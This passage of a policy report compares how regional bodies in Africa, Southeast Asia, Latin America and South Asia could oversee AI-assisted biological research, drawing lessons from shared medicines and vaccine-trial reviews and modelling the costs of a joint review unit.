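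Three African states, Comoros, Namibia and South Sudan, ratified the convention during this period. Even if all three then filed reports, they would account for only three of the 21 additional states. The others had already joined but had either chosen not to report or had nobody to do it.

So many governments are unlikely to have made the same decision within five years by coincidence. The Global Partnership's Africa programme had been encouraging them to report since 2020, with help from United Nations staff. In *Global Partnership led Signature Initiative to Mitigate Biological Threats in Africa (SIMBA)*, Kebede and James call the donor programme a driving force behind Africa CDC's initiative. Kebede works for Africa CDC and James for Brown University's Pandemic Center, so both have reason to thank donors, but the timing supports their claim.

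Africa CDC's own contribution is harder to isolate. Compliance with the convention is one of the aims of its initiative, and its working groups bring together officials who might otherwise never meet. But over roughly the same years, it got only eight states to start work on the model law. The most likely reason for the difference is that a report needs one willing office and some outside advice, while a law needs several ministries to agree on who is in charge.

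Comparing African states in the donor programme with Asian and Latin American states outside it would help show how much the programme achieved. If reporting rose just as fast in the states outside it, something else was responsible. It would also help to know which African states keep reporting once donors stop reminding them.

The Index's count of 34 reporting states includes any that has filed at least once in three years, although the reports are due annually. Only eight African countries record which facilities hold dangerous pathogens, so at least 26 of the 34 have no such record to consult when they fill in the forms. Officials who have to telephone laboratories for the report could also ask what each one stores, keep the answers in a secure national list, and update it every April.

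## Regional cooperation in Southeast Asia, Latin America and South Asia

African laboratories can ask Africa CDC for checklists, training courses or help with draft laws. Southeast Asia, Latin America and South Asia each lack a single regional agency that offers all three. Southeast Asian governments have come closest to building one, and they have also put AI safety on their regional agenda. But they handle biosafety and AI in separate meetings, and neither set of meetings has produced a binding rule on biological AI.

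### How ASEAN decides

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has had eleven members since Timor-Leste joined in October 2025. Its charter requires members to decide by consensus and not to interfere in each other's internal affairs. One government can therefore block a regional rule on laboratories, and no ASEAN official can inspect a laboratory in Vietnam unless Vietnam agrees. Members pay equal shares of the ASEAN Secretariat's budget, which limits the budget to what the poorest can afford, so technical programmes depend heavily on donors.

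ASEAN can make binding agreements when its members want them. In 2002, its members signed a treaty on the smoke from forest fires that regularly drifts across their borders. Indonesia, where many of the fires burn, didn't ratify it until 2014, and the smoke has returned since. Negotiators have also finished a binding agreement on the digital economy that includes cooperation on AI. ASEAN's secretary-general told ministers in Shanghai in July that members would sign it in November (Kao, 2026, *Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance*). As with Africa's free trade agreement, the prospect of trade gives governments a reason to sign.

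### A biosafety network that is still being set up

Biosecurity has risen on Southeast Asia's agenda, partly because biotechnology is advancing rapidly, according to *Emerging Biosecurity Landscape in Southeast Asia* (2025), from the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS). RSIS, a graduate school and think tank in Singapore, has written much of the public analysis on the subject.

The main regional text is a declaration that the leaders of ASEAN (2024) adopted in Laos in October 2024. They promised to:

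- create an ASEAN Biosafety and Biosecurity Network
- write or strengthen national laws, and explore minimum standards
- uphold responsible research, to prevent problems with dual-use work
- improve the storage and transport of dangerous samples
- train and certify staff
- support laboratories that each country can afford to maintain

The other two commitments are to coordinate between ministries and to make health ministers responsible for follow-up. The declaration has no legal force of its own, and the NUS Centre for International Law's *2024 ASEAN Leaders' Declaration on Strengthening Regional Biosafety, and Biosecurity* (2024) lists its entry into force as "Not Applicable".

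The declaration doesn't mention AI, but its commitment on dual-use research covers dangerous pathogens and toxins "and related data". A virus's genome is data about a pathogen, so the network could discuss AI-designed changes to a dangerous virus without asking leaders for a new text. The wording would be harder to apply to a design tool, or to a harmful protein unrelated to any known pathogen.

The network has been slow to form. When officials met Canadian and other partners in January 2025 at Wilton Park, a British government conference centre, it had no governance structure or terms of reference (Wilton Park's *Strengthening Biosecurity and Health-Security Collaboration in the ASEAN Region* (2025)). The meeting called for a review of members' laws, using existing assessments where possible, and a plan of action led by Laos (Wilton Park's *Recommendations and next steps*). Officials held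 a second meeting on setting up the network that September, according to The Peninsula's *ASEAN moves to strengthen regional biosafety, biosecurity* (2025). In June 2026, 20 months after the declaration, RSIS's *Beyond Pandemic Preparedness* was still urging ASEAN to make the network operational.

RSIS also noted that ASEAN's strategic plan for social and cultural cooperation, adopted in May 2025, mentions biosafety and biosecurity but not the network. RSIS cautions that this doesn't necessarily mean ASEAN has lost interest. Still, officials will find it harder to get staff and money for a body the plan leaves out.

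The plan names the ASEAN Centre for Public Health Emergencies and Emerging Diseases (ACPHEED), which leaders announced in 2020 with money promised by Japan and Australia. Indonesia, Thailand and Vietnam all wanted to host it, so ASEAN divided the work between them. Vietnam took prevention and preparedness, Indonesia took detection and risk assessment, and Thailand took response. One suggestion at Wilton Park was for ACPHEED to oversee the biosafety network once the centre formally existed (*Regional Coordination and Network Development*, 2025). That would avoid creating another secretariat. But ACPHEED's main job is outbreaks, so it would have to hire people who understand laboratory security and, eventually, AI.

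Most of the practical work currently happens through the Mitigation of Biological Threats Programme, which Canada supports. The 2024 declaration commends the programme's work on inventories of dangerous pathogens and on links between laboratories. The programme's 2025 meeting brought together regional leaders and more than 18 international partners, and its third phase runs from 2024 to 2027 (Global Partnership's *Development partners bolster ASEAN's biosafety* (2025)). The network could therefore need a new source of money soon after it opens.

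China is also offering help. The *Co-Chairs' Summary* published by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA, 2025) lists biosafety and biosecurity as a priority of the ASEAN–China plan for 2026 to 2030. The participants endorsed Chinese-backed guidelines for scientists' codes of conduct and reaffirmed the right to peaceful uses of biotechnology, which developing countries defend under Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention.

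### Biology in ASEAN's AI texts

In February 2024, ASEAN issued its Guide on AI Governance and Ethics, a practical manual for organisations that use traditional AI, the kind that classifies or predicts (ASEAN, 2024). Fong (2024) points out in *From Paper to Practice* that the guide is voluntary and serves organisations more than governments.

The Guide sorts AI systems by how much human supervision they need. As Okolo and Raji describe it, a minimal-risk system can run largely by itself, while a high-risk one needs a person in control at all times. This suits a system that might wrongly turn down a loan application, but it does little about someone who deliberately asks a design tool for a more dangerous virus, because the person in control is the one misusing the tool.

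NTI criticised the Guide for leaving out biosecurity, but this soon stopped being true of ASEAN's AI policy as a whole. The Expanded Guide, which ASEAN (2025) published in January 2025, warns that malicious people could use generative AI to obtain dangerous information and create biological weapons.

The Expanded Guide mentions biological risk in one sentence, in a section on risks "for future consideration". Its recommendations on data, testing, incident reporting, security and safety research include no biological measures. It put these risks in a separate section partly because the most advanced models were not yet widespread in the region. That reason is much weaker now, because a student in Jakarta can download models far stronger than those of early 2025.

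Some of the recommendations could still be useful for biology. One is that ASEAN consider a shared list of preferred testing tools, and the Expanded Guide gives Project Moonshot as an example. This free software from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation runs standard tests and simulated attacks on language models, then presents the results in a form that people without technical training can understand. ASEAN could add tests of whether a model refuses dangerous biology requests, although the software wouldn't help test protein-design tools.

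A second network may eventually do this work. On 26 October 2025, ASEAN's leaders adopted a declaration to establish an AI Safety Network (AI SAFE) (ASEAN, 2025). MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network* (2025) lists it among Malaysia's priority economic projects for its year as ASEAN's chair. The secretariat will be in Kuala Lumpur, according to The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026). CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management* describes the network as voluntary and respectful of national sovereignty.

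Kao said in July that ASEAN would formally establish AI SAFE by the end of 2026. His speech was about governing AI but didn't mention biological risks. The AI declaration he expected leaders to adopt in November was about helping small businesses grow.

ASEAN could soon have a biosafety network under its health ministers and an AI safety network under its digital ministers, with neither clearly responsible for an AI model that designs viruses. At very little cost, ASEAN could set up a joint working group of two or three people from each network before the two develop separate procedures.

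### The RSIS proposals

The RSIS report *Convergence of Biotechnologies and Artificial Intelligence* (Trajano, Jeselyn and Caballero-Anthony, December 2025) contains the most detailed advice to ASEAN on this gap. Its five proposals are mainly for ASEAN as a whole, but each would also require action by member states.

| Proposal | What it would require of member states |
|---|---|
| Use existing and planned ASEAN health bodies for regular talks on AI and biological risks | Send health and digital officials to the same meetings |
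| Promote self-regulation by scientists and companies | Very little, beyond supporting professional associations |
| Agree on common principles such as accountability, auditability and traceability | Be open about the sources, methods and limits of the AI tools they use to monitor disease |
| Build AI and regulatory skills across the region | Share expertise if they have it, and release staff for training if they don't |
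| Involve scientists, ethicists, businesses and civil society | Open up discussions that officials might otherwise hold alone |

The proposals fit ASEAN's rules well. None needs a treaty or an inspector, and a government could accept all five without giving up any control. Trajano and colleagues openly prefer transparency to verification, so governments would explain what they are doing but nobody would check. This is probably the most that ASEAN would accept at present. In an RSIS commentary seven months earlier, two of the three had also suggested regional committees on AI and bioethics, along with "joint monitoring initiatives", but the December proposals don't include joint monitoring.

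Self-regulation is the weakest of the five. Trajano and colleagues themselves warn that private AI laboratories, start-ups and universities can do powerful research outside government control. A voluntary code, such as the one from the Biorisk Association of Singapore, can help a careful scientist notice a problem, but a company can ignore the code without consequence.

Professional associations may be more useful for avoiding ASEAN's slow procedures. In 2024, the biorisk associations of Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines launched a joint project to share good practice on protecting biotechnology and AI tools from misuse. They didn't need every ASEAN government to agree first. The project can't change the law, but it could write and test a review form that governments later adopt.

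The five proposals also leave out the most concrete measures available, which are screening DNA orders, testing AI models for dangerous biological abilities and asking about AI on research forms. Trajano and colleagues describe the region's standards for dual-use research as new and widely varied, so a common set of questions for review committees would be a sensible first product of the talks they want.

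Some of the report's examples of risk are less convincing than its proposals. It suggests that AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, could help attackers design weapons against people with particular genetic traits. Knowing a protein's shape is far from enough to make such a weapon. The proposals would be worth considering even if this danger never arose.

RSIS presented the report at a conference in Kuala Lumpur in June 2026. Health officials from the ASEAN Secretariat received the panel well, according to RSIS's own account in *The Emerging Biosecurity Landscape in Southeast Asia* (2026). There is no public sign yet that ASEAN has adopted any of the five proposals.

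### Singapore and its neighbours

By mid-2024, six ASEAN members had national AI policies, and Singapore alone had issued 25 governance initiatives, according to an ASEAN business bulletin (2024). Brunei, Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar had no national AI policy. Laos has therefore led the region's work on biosafety without an AI policy of its own, at least at first.

Singapore has an AI safety institute that belongs to the international testing network, a law on dangerous biological agents, and an environment agency that uses AI to predict dengue outbreaks. It could test an open-weight model for biological risks and share the results with its neighbours. ASEAN's non-interference rule would not prevent this, because nobody would have to enter another country's laboratory.

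Deciding who sees the results would be harder. A detailed report on what a model can do is hazardous, and some members would hesitate to share it with Myanmar, where the army seized power in 2021. But Myanmar is a member of ASEAN, which works by consensus. Singapore could give every government a short summary and share the details only with agencies that can store them securely, although the governments left out might object.

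Although Thailand is poorer than Singapore, it ranked fifth in the world in the 2021 Global Health Security Index, well ahead of Singapore, and has trained field epidemiologists for decades. A Cambodian ministry might learn more from Thailand about detecting outbreaks and more from Singapore about testing models.

### Latin America and the Caribbean

Latin America has four regional bodies that could each take on part of biosecurity governance, but no clear public evidence shows that any of them oversees biological AI.

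The Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), which is also WHO's office for the Americas, is the nearest equivalent to Africa CDC. It advises health ministries, supports laboratories and passes on outbreak alerts, but it can't regulate companies or universities. It also runs a fund through which governments buy vaccines together, so its members are used to sharing a service when that saves money. PAHO's published AI principles concern the use of AI in public health.

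Mercosur, a trade bloc that includes Argentina, Brazil, Paraguay, Uruguay and Bolivia, has the strongest legal tools of the four. Its decisions bind members, though each usually has to write them into national law first. In 2008 Mercosur agreed on common rules for moving infectious substances between members. It could presumably set similar rules for synthetic DNA, which is also traded, but any member can block a decision.

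The Caribbean Public Health Agency, based in Trinidad, provides a reference laboratory for small states that would struggle to run their own. It has no authority over research. But an island with 100,000 people is unlikely ever to employ a specialist in AI and virology, and the agency would be a natural place for one because it already tests samples for its members.

The Organization of American States (OAS) works on misuse most directly, though governments are free to decline its help. Its counter-terrorism committee helps governments write the laws against weapons proliferation that UN Security Council resolution 1540 requires. The OAS has also supported reviews in which two countries examine each other's progress, starting with Chile and Colombia in 2017. In 2019, the EU agreed to pay for an OAS project on biological safety and security in Latin America.

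Ministers deal with AI in yet another forum. In October 2023, Chile hosted a summit that produced the Santiago Declaration on AI ethics, which adopts all ten of UNESCO's principles. Okolo and Raji say the declaration emphasises human rights, data protection and indigenous knowledge, but doesn't sort AI systems by risk. They don't mention biological misuse in their account of it. A working group led by Chile proposed an intergovernmental council on AI for Latin America, and ministers met again in Montevideo in October 2024. If governments create the council, its plan to harmonise national AI policies would give it an obvious reason to consult PAHO about biological models.

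The main obstacle in Latin America is that these responsibilities are split among bodies with different members. A government that wanted a regional rule on biological AI would have to approach one body about health, another about trade and a third about weapons. Brazil belongs to PAHO, Mercosur and the OAS and has a large biotechnology sector, so it is well placed to raise the subject in all three.

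### South Asia without SAARC

The South Asian Association for Regional Cooperation (SAARC) has eight members, including India and Pakistan, and a secretariat in Kathmandu. Its charter requires unanimous decisions and keeps bilateral disputes off the agenda. Its leaders last held a summit in 2014. They were due to meet in Islamabad in 2016, but India and several others pulled out after militants attacked an Indian army base. India and Pakistan fought again in May 2025, which made a revival even less likely.

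COVID-19 briefly brought SAARC's governments together. In March 2020, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, held a video meeting with the other governments and offered $10 million for an emergency fund. India and Pakistan then disagreed over whether the SAARC secretariat should manage the money. A hypothetical AI-designed virus is unlikely to settle that disagreement, since an actual pandemic did not.

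India has far more biotechnology expertise than any of its neighbours and can help them directly, but their access to that help then depends on the Indian government. In early 2021, India donated COVID-19 vaccines to several neighbours, then held back exports when its own cases soared, leaving people in Nepal and Bangladesh waiting for second doses. India could just as suddenly stop providing a service for testing AI models or screening DNA orders.

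India also works through groups that exclude Pakistan. BIMSTEC links it with Bangladesh, Bhutan, Myanmar, Nepal, Sri Lanka and Thailand, and has a secretariat in Dhaka. It could discuss laboratory standards, but it too decides by consensus, and it has no clear public record of work on biological AI. Through the Quad, its partnership with the United States, Japan and Australia, India agreed in 2024 to use AI to explore biological data from non-human organisms, though the project is meant to produce discoveries rather than oversight. In BRICS, India has joined calls for wider participation in AI governance.

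None of these groups would help much with an outbreak on the border between India and Pakistan, where Lahore and Amritsar are only about 50 kilometres apart. Even WHO places the two countries in different regions, so their officials don't meet in the same regional committee. A direct telephone line between their disease-control agencies would be a more realistic goal than a South Asian framework.

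### The EU's Centres of Excellence

A donor-run network reaches many of the countries that these regional bodies serve poorly. The European Union launched its CBRN Centres of Excellence in 2010 to reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The centres are mostly groups of officials rather than laboratories. More than 60 countries take part, in regions that cover much of Africa, Asia and the Middle East, and the Southeast Asian secretariat is in Manila. The original regions did not include Latin America.

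A government joins the network voluntarily and appoints one official as its contact. It then forms a national team from the relevant ministries, fills in a questionnaire about its needs and writes an action plan. The EU pays for projects, often shared by several countries, and UNICRI, a United Nations research institute, helps run the network. The national team may be the most useful part, because it brings health, police and customs officials together. It would be easy to add someone from the ministry responsible for AI.

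The European Court of Auditors, which checks EU spending, reviewed the network in 2014 and again in 2018. The second review found improvements, including more expert support for the regional secretariats. But the European Commission had been too slow to respond to some countries' requests for help with their needs assessments and action plans. It also hadn't turned the network's broad aim into specific objectives with indicators, so the auditors couldn't establish how far the network had reduced the risks.

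That last finding matters most to anyone planning similar work on AI. Africa CDC's training programme has the same weakness. The review dates from 2018, so it can't show how well the network performs now. There is also no clear public evidence of a dedicated programme on biological AI.

### The regions compared

| Body | Legal force | Secretariat | Funding | Coverage of biological AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
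| ASEAN Biosafety and Biosecurity Network | None; based on a political declaration | Not settled; ACPHEED suggested | Canada and other partners support the preparatory work | Not mentioned, though "related data" could cover some of it |
| ASEAN AI SAFE | Voluntary | Kuala Lumpur | No clear public figure | No specific work found; a separate ASEAN guide mentions biological weapons |
| PAHO | Mostly advisory | Washington | Members and donors | None found |
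| Mercosur | Binding, usually after members adopt national rules | Montevideo | Members | None found |
| Caribbean Public Health Agency | No power over research | Port of Spain | Members and donors | None found |
| OAS work on resolution 1540 | Voluntary help with a binding UN duty | Washington | Members and donors | None found |
| SAARC | Needs unanimity; no summit since 2014 | Kathmandu | Members | None found |
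| BIMSTEC | Needs consensus | Dhaka | Members | None found |
| EU CBRN Centres of Excellence | Voluntary | Regional offices, including Manila | EU | No dedicated programme found |

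## The argument for regional oversight, its objections and its alternatives

None of the regional bodies in Africa, Southeast Asia, Latin America or South Asia has a clear public record of reviewing biological AI for its members, so nobody can yet judge regional oversight by its results. The nearest substitute is medicines regulation, in which African countries have shared work for twenty years. The case for regional oversight also combines five separate claims, and some have much better support than others:

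- Neighbouring countries can share experts who are scarce in all of them.
- Biological projects and outbreaks cross borders, so oversight should too.
- A common standard stops risky work from moving to the country with the weakest rules.
- A group of countries can bargain better with AI developers and DNA suppliers than one country can.
- People are more likely to accept rules that their own region has written.

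### Testing the five claims

The shortage of experts is much worse in some countries than in their neighbours. Tanzania's medicines regulator has 92 factory inspectors, South Sudan's has three and Burundi's has two, according to *Performance analysis of EAC joint GMP inspections (2016–2022)*, a study of inspections in the East African Community (EAC). *Eight years of the East African Community Medicines Regulatory Harmonization initiative* (Mashingia, Ahonkhai and colleagues, 2020) reports that Burundi also trained four pharmacists to assess medicines and lost all four to other jobs. People who understand both virology and AI are even harder to find and keep. Sharing experts doesn't increase their number, however, and a regional panel that borrows a small country's only specialist could delay work at home. The German Marshall Fund notes that companies and scientific institutions, as well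 as governments, have expertise on biological risk, so a panel could also recruit outside government.

Projects and outbreaks cross borders, which is a good argument for international cooperation but only a partial one for organising it by region. In 2026, a traveller carried Bundibugyo virus from Congo to Uganda before anyone had identified it. But the countries involved are often in different regions. A laboratory in Accra is more likely to buy its DNA from another continent than from Togo, and its main research partner may be in London.

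There is much less evidence that risky work moves to the country with the weakest rules. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* points out that customers have a reason to switch to DNA suppliers that skip screening, because those suppliers can ship sooner. Moving a laboratory is far harder than switching suppliers, since it requires new equipment, staff and permits.

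East African drug companies offer a closer parallel because they can choose between a joint regional review and separate national ones. Some complained to researchers that the joint review held them to international standards that some national regulators waived, such as proof that a generic medicine acts in the body like the original. *What makes joint assessment procedures attractive to the innovative industry* reports that many preferred the national route, mainly because they found it faster. Applicants will often take the easier route if they have a choice, so a common standard would have to be compulsory in every member state. Few regional bodies have the power to make it compulsory.

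The argument that a regional bloc would have more bargaining power depends on the size of its market. AI companies accept European rules because they want European customers, but ten small, poor markets combined are still a small market. The Swiss company Roche took two cancer medicines through East Africa's first joint review and could then have registered them in every member state, but it chose only three. A bloc would probably do better to ask for something companies can easily provide, such as a summary of a developer's biological tests before release, or a supplier's reasons for refusing orders from the region.

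The legitimacy claim is plausible because many developing countries resent export controls they had no part in writing. Trajano and colleagues also expect that ASEAN would gain legitimacy by involving scientists, ethicists, businesses and civil society. But a regional office can seem remote too. The heads of East Africa's medicines regulators wanted more say in their joint programme because the EAC secretariat, and sometimes its foreign partners, had tended to set the agenda. Similarly, a scientist in Lusaka may not see a biosecurity rule as local if it was drafted in Addis Ababa with Canadian money.

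### A project in three countries

Suppose the scientist in Lagos has a partner in Nairobi with better facilities for animal research. She designs the new protein in Lagos, a company in Shenzhen makes the DNA and ships it to Nairobi, and her partner builds and tests the virus there.

An African rule for such projects could require every review form to include the same questions about AI tools. The committee in the country where the design takes place would send the answers to the committee in the country where the testing takes place. Buyers would have to use DNA suppliers that screen their orders.

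| Stage | Who could check | Without a regional rule | With a regional rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design in Lagos | The university's committee and Nigeria's biosafety agency | They may hear nothing, because nobody in Nigeria will handle the modified virus | The committee receives a short declaration and sends it to Nairobi |
| DNA order in Shenzhen | The supplier | It has the sequence and the customer's name, but may not screen either | It has to screen if it wants to keep its African customers |
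| DNA order in Shenzhen | The Chinese government | It has no national screening policy, so it probably hears nothing | No change |
| Testing in Nairobi | The university's committee and Kenya's biosafety authority | They learn about the virus, its risk group and the containment plan, but perhaps not about the design tool | They also learn what the scientist asked the tool to improve |
| An outbreak near Nairobi | Kenya's health ministry | Its staff have to discover that the project exists | They can look it up and telephone Lagos |

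Without the rule, no one has all the relevant information. The supplier knows the sequence but not the experiment, the reviewers in Nairobi know the experiment but not how the protein came about, and the reviewers in Lagos may know none of this. Masisi and colleagues warn that dividing work in this way makes it unclear who has authority in most African states.

Kenya could fix much of this alone by adding the questions about AI to its own forms. A regional rule would add a contact in Lagos who could confirm the answers. It would also protect people if the scientist's partner worked in a country where no committee asked these questions.

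No African rule could directly bind the supplier in Shenzhen. If the supplier were in South Africa, and South Africa had adopted the rule, a regulator there could require it to screen every order. The rule also would not catch a scientist who lied about her design.

### What a shared review unit might cost

The financial case for sharing comes from fixed costs. A unit that reviews AI-assisted biology needs salaries, secure computers and an office whether it handles one proposal a year or fifty. If F is the fixed cost per year, n is the number of reviews per year and v is the additional cost of each review, then:

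average cost per review = F/n + v

The figures below are invented to illustrate the formula, with F set at $1,000,000, v at $5,000 and the number of difficult proposals at four per state each year.

| | Reviews a year | Fixed cost per review | Total cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state alone | 4 | $250,000 | $255,000 |
| Ten states together | 40 | $25,000 | $30,000 |

Ten separate units would cost $10.2 million a year, while one shared unit would cost $1.2 million plus the costs of coordination, such as travel, translation, legal advice and meetings. Those coordination costs would have to reach $9 million a year to cancel out the saving.

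That comparison makes the shared unit look better than it is, because a ministry with only four proposals to review each year would be more likely to hire an outside specialist for each one than to set up a million-dollar office. If the specialist charged $20,000 per review, the state would spend $80,000 a year, compared with $120,000 for its share of the regional unit. On these figures, the region would need at least 67 reviews a year before the unit became cheaper. A region with fewer difficult proposals should start with a list of specialists whom it pays by the case.

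Large countries would also gain much less than small ones. A state that handled 200 reviews a year on its own would pay $10,000 for each. If it let the ten small states use its unit, the average would fall to about $9,200, and coordination costs could easily cancel that saving. A country like Nigeria or India would need some other reason to take part, such as influence or the safety of its own border areas.

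The formula also assumes that the shared review replaces the national ones. If every state repeats the review afterwards, taxpayers pay for both.

### Five designs and what states give up

Governments can share oversight without handing over the final decision. The five designs below are listed roughly from least to most loss of national control.

| Design | How it would work | What a state gives up |
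|---|---|---|
| Model law | A regional body drafts a text for each state to adapt | Nothing until its own parliament acts |
| Joint expert panel | Specialists from several states advise on difficult proposals | Some staff time, and some confidentiality for its researchers |
| Shared screening service | One team helps DNA suppliers and importers check orders and customers | An annual payment, and some control over commercial data |
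| Regional testing centre | One secure facility tests AI models and design tools for all members | A larger annual payment, and sole control over who sees hazardous results |
| Mutual recognition | A state accepts another state's approval as if it were its own | The right to decide separately |

Countries can easily agree on a model law because it requires little of them. The African Union adopted one for medicines in 2016. *The African Medicines Agency* (Ismail, Darko and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 2019 only five countries had fully written it into national law and another 13 were working on it.

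Mutual recognition could save the most work, but governments rarely agree to it. By 2020, the only formal agreement of this kind in East Africa was a promise by Zanzibar, which is part of Tanzania, to recognise the decisions of Tanzania's medicines regulator. East African regulators did agree to a more limited version for factories, recognising a manufacturing site's certificate if it came from two of their three most experienced members, Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda.

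A similar "two out of three" rule could work for DNA suppliers, since a supplier in Shenzhen follows the same procedures whether its customer is in Kampala or Kigali. It would work badly for laboratories, because an approval from Kampala can't show that a safety cabinet in Bujumbura works. Someone would still have to inspect the cabinet.

A testing centre would be the hardest of the five to set up. Its members would have to agree on a host country, fund it every year and decide which governments could read reports on what a dangerous model can do. A screening service would raise fewer security problems, but suppliers would worry about showing customers' designs to a team that also works with their competitors. An expert panel is the most realistic place to begin because it can first meet by video call and each state keeps its power to decide.

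### Joint reviews of Ebola vaccine trials

WHO set up the African Vaccine Regulatory Forum (AVAREF) in 2006, after a survey found that African countries' oversight of vaccine trials was weak. The forum brings together national regulators and ethics committees, often with advisers from Europe and North America. Its hardest test was the West African Ebola epidemic, when regulators had to decide on trials of new vaccines with very little human data. *The Role of The African Vaccine Regulatory Forum (AVAREF)* (Akanmori, Mukanga and colleagues, 2018) records how long the different kinds of review took.

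| Type of review | Trial | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Each country alone | Small early trials in Mali, Gabon and Kenya | 2–3 weeks |
| One country with outside experts | Large late-stage trial in Guinea | 2 weeks |
| Several countries together | Early trial of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine in four countries | 1–3 months |
| Several countries together | Mid-stage trial of the GSK vaccine in five countries | 3 months |

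The joint reviews took longest, but they covered trials in several countries, so the figures don't show that cooperation slowed them. All of these reviews were quicker than is usual in the region. The review in Guinea may be the best model for biosecurity, because a single government kept the power to decide and got the expertise it lacked from outside.

The forum also had failures. One trial's sponsor withdrew an application because the vaccine expired before approval came. Ethics committees and regulators often asked the same questions, which wasted time. Training on inspecting trial sites never took place as planned, and only one country audited a site before its trial began.

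*Enhancing Reciprocity, Equity and Quality of Ethics Review for Multisite Research* describes AVAREF's joint review as the only working system of cross-border ethics approval based on mutual recognition that its writers knew of. The Ebola work does not fully fit that description. Regulators from Ghana, Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda met in Arusha in February 2015 to examine the Johnson & Johnson trial, but *Implementation of accelerated research* calls their review preliminary. The regulators agreed on a deadline for decisions, and each country then carried out its own review.

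AVAREF has continued to operate since then, which is an achievement for a network without a treaty. *Vaccine-Preventable Disease Control in the WHO African Region* reports that it has coordinated a joint review of an mpox vaccine and helped countries register vaccines against malaria and meningitis.

### Joint assessments in East Africa

East African regulators have reviewed ordinary medicines together since 2015. A company applies to Tanzania's regulator, which has until day 10 to check that the file is complete. Two national regulators assess the file by day 65, and representatives of all seven national regulators discuss it by day 90. They send the company any questions and aim to make a final recommendation by day 300, according to *Evaluation of the Effectiveness and Efficiency of the East African Community* joint procedure. The company must then apply and pay again in each country where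 it wants to sell the medicine, because the East African Community's secretariat has no power to approve it (*Industrial perceptions of medicines regulatory harmonization in the East African Community*).

By August 2019, the regulators had jointly assessed 83 applications and recommended 36. The median time was 372 days, including 170 that companies spent answering questions. The median fell to 240 days in 2019. *Pharmaceutical regulatory harmonization in Africa* (Niyibizi, Mugisha and colleagues, 2026), a review of 19 sources, also reports a large improvement, from a median of 553 days to 259. After about ten years, the regulators had reviewed roughly 202 products and recommended 107 (*Evaluation of good review practices in member authorities*).

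Most of the problems arose after a product was recommended, when national regulators were supposed to register it within three months. Tanzania and Zanzibar took 60 to 90 days, while Kenya, Rwanda and Uganda took 120 to 180. Burundi took between 334 and 912 days, though it had registered only two products. Companies caused some of these delays, because the count includes the time they took to apply. Even so, only one product had been registered by as many as five regulators.

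Mashingia and colleagues report that even experienced regulators sometimes refused to rely fully on each other's work. Less experienced ones often preferred to build their own skills. That preference is understandable, since a regulator that always relies on Tanzania's will never learn to do the work itself, but it removes much of the saving from a shared review.

The programme's largest effect may have been on national reviews. It introduced a common application format in 2015, and over the next two years companies used it for more than 3,500 applications made directly to national regulators, while the joint procedure received 49 over roughly the same period. In Kenya, national review times fell from an estimated 24 months in 2012 to between 8 and 14 months in 2017. The common format was only one reason for the drop, and many of the people reporting these results ran or funded the programme.

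### The African Medicines Agency

The African Union adopted a treaty for a continental medicines agency in February 2019. It entered into force in November 2021, and the agency began work in October 2025. By late October 2026, 34 of the Union's 55 members had ratified the treaty, according to allAfrica's *African Countries Must Act On the Call to Ratify the Ama Treaty*.

The agency gives scientific opinions, but national regulators decide whether to approve a medicine. In the European Union, by contrast, a central approval is valid in every member state. Ismail and colleagues, who include the African agency's director-general, argue that leaving the decision to national regulators was critical to winning political support for the treaty.

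An older African Union programme piloted the procedure before the agency opened. Eighteen manufacturers proposed 64 products, and the organisers shortlisted 24, then removed three that didn't meet the pilot's terms. Twelve of the remaining 21 received a positive opinion, two received a negative one, and seven had to wait for the next phase. The positive opinions took 194 to 208 days, within the 210-day target.

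Some governments acted on these opinions quickly. Côte d'Ivoire approved a product within two working days, Tanzania within 10, Ghana within 21 and Zambia within 28. Other regulators went back to full national reviews, partly because their laws didn't let them rely on another body's review or because nobody had told them what to do next. It is unclear how many countries have fixed their laws, because Ismail and colleagues say in one passage that 31 have suitable provisions and in another that "only a subset" of the 31 ratifying states do.

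The African Medicines Agency is too new to judge. It inaugurated its seven technical committees only on 26 October 2026 (African Medicines Agency, 2026), and *Substandard and Falsified Medicines, Regulatory Capacity and Public Health* describes its joint reviews and inspections as still at an early or pilot stage this year.

### How far the comparison holds

A drug company wants approval and will pay for it, so it has a reason to send regulators a complete file. A biologist gains nothing from an extra review of her experiment and may try to avoid one. Speed also matters more to her, because a 240-day wait that might be tolerable for a medicine sold for decades could outlast a research grant.

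The bigger difference is that reviews of experiments involve less duplication than reviews of medicines. Ten countries may each review the same pill because a company wants to sell it in all ten, whereas an experiment usually takes place in one laboratory and needs one review. Pooling can bring a better specialist to that review, but there are no duplicate reviews for it to eliminate.

One competent assessment of an AI model or DNA supplier could serve all ten countries, as it could for a medicine, because scientists in each country can download the same design tool or order from the same company in Shenzhen. Regional bodies should focus their shared work on models and suppliers and leave most research proposals to local committees, which can ask a panel for help.

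### Objections and replies

A regional body usually can't punish anyone who ignores it. Medicines regulators in East Africa have delayed acting on joint recommendations for months without penalty, and a biosecurity panel would have no more power over a careless university. The solution is to tie the panel's advice to powers that national authorities already have. A research council could withhold a grant until the applicant had responded to the panel. A national regulator could promise to accept the panel's opinion within 30 days or explain in writing why it disagreed. The government would still make the decision, but officials would find it much harder to ignore the panel's opinion.

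Ratification is slow (the African Union's cybersecurity convention took nine years), so a treaty written for today's AI models could be out of date when it takes effect. But the two schemes with the longest records, AVAREF and the East African joint assessments, began without a binding agreement that member countries would accept each other's decisions. Governments can set up a panel through an exchange of letters and save the treaty for things that need one, such as sharing evidence for a prosecution. However, informal arrangements depend on the goodwill of particular people, and East Africa's programme lost momentum when its leaders changed jobs.

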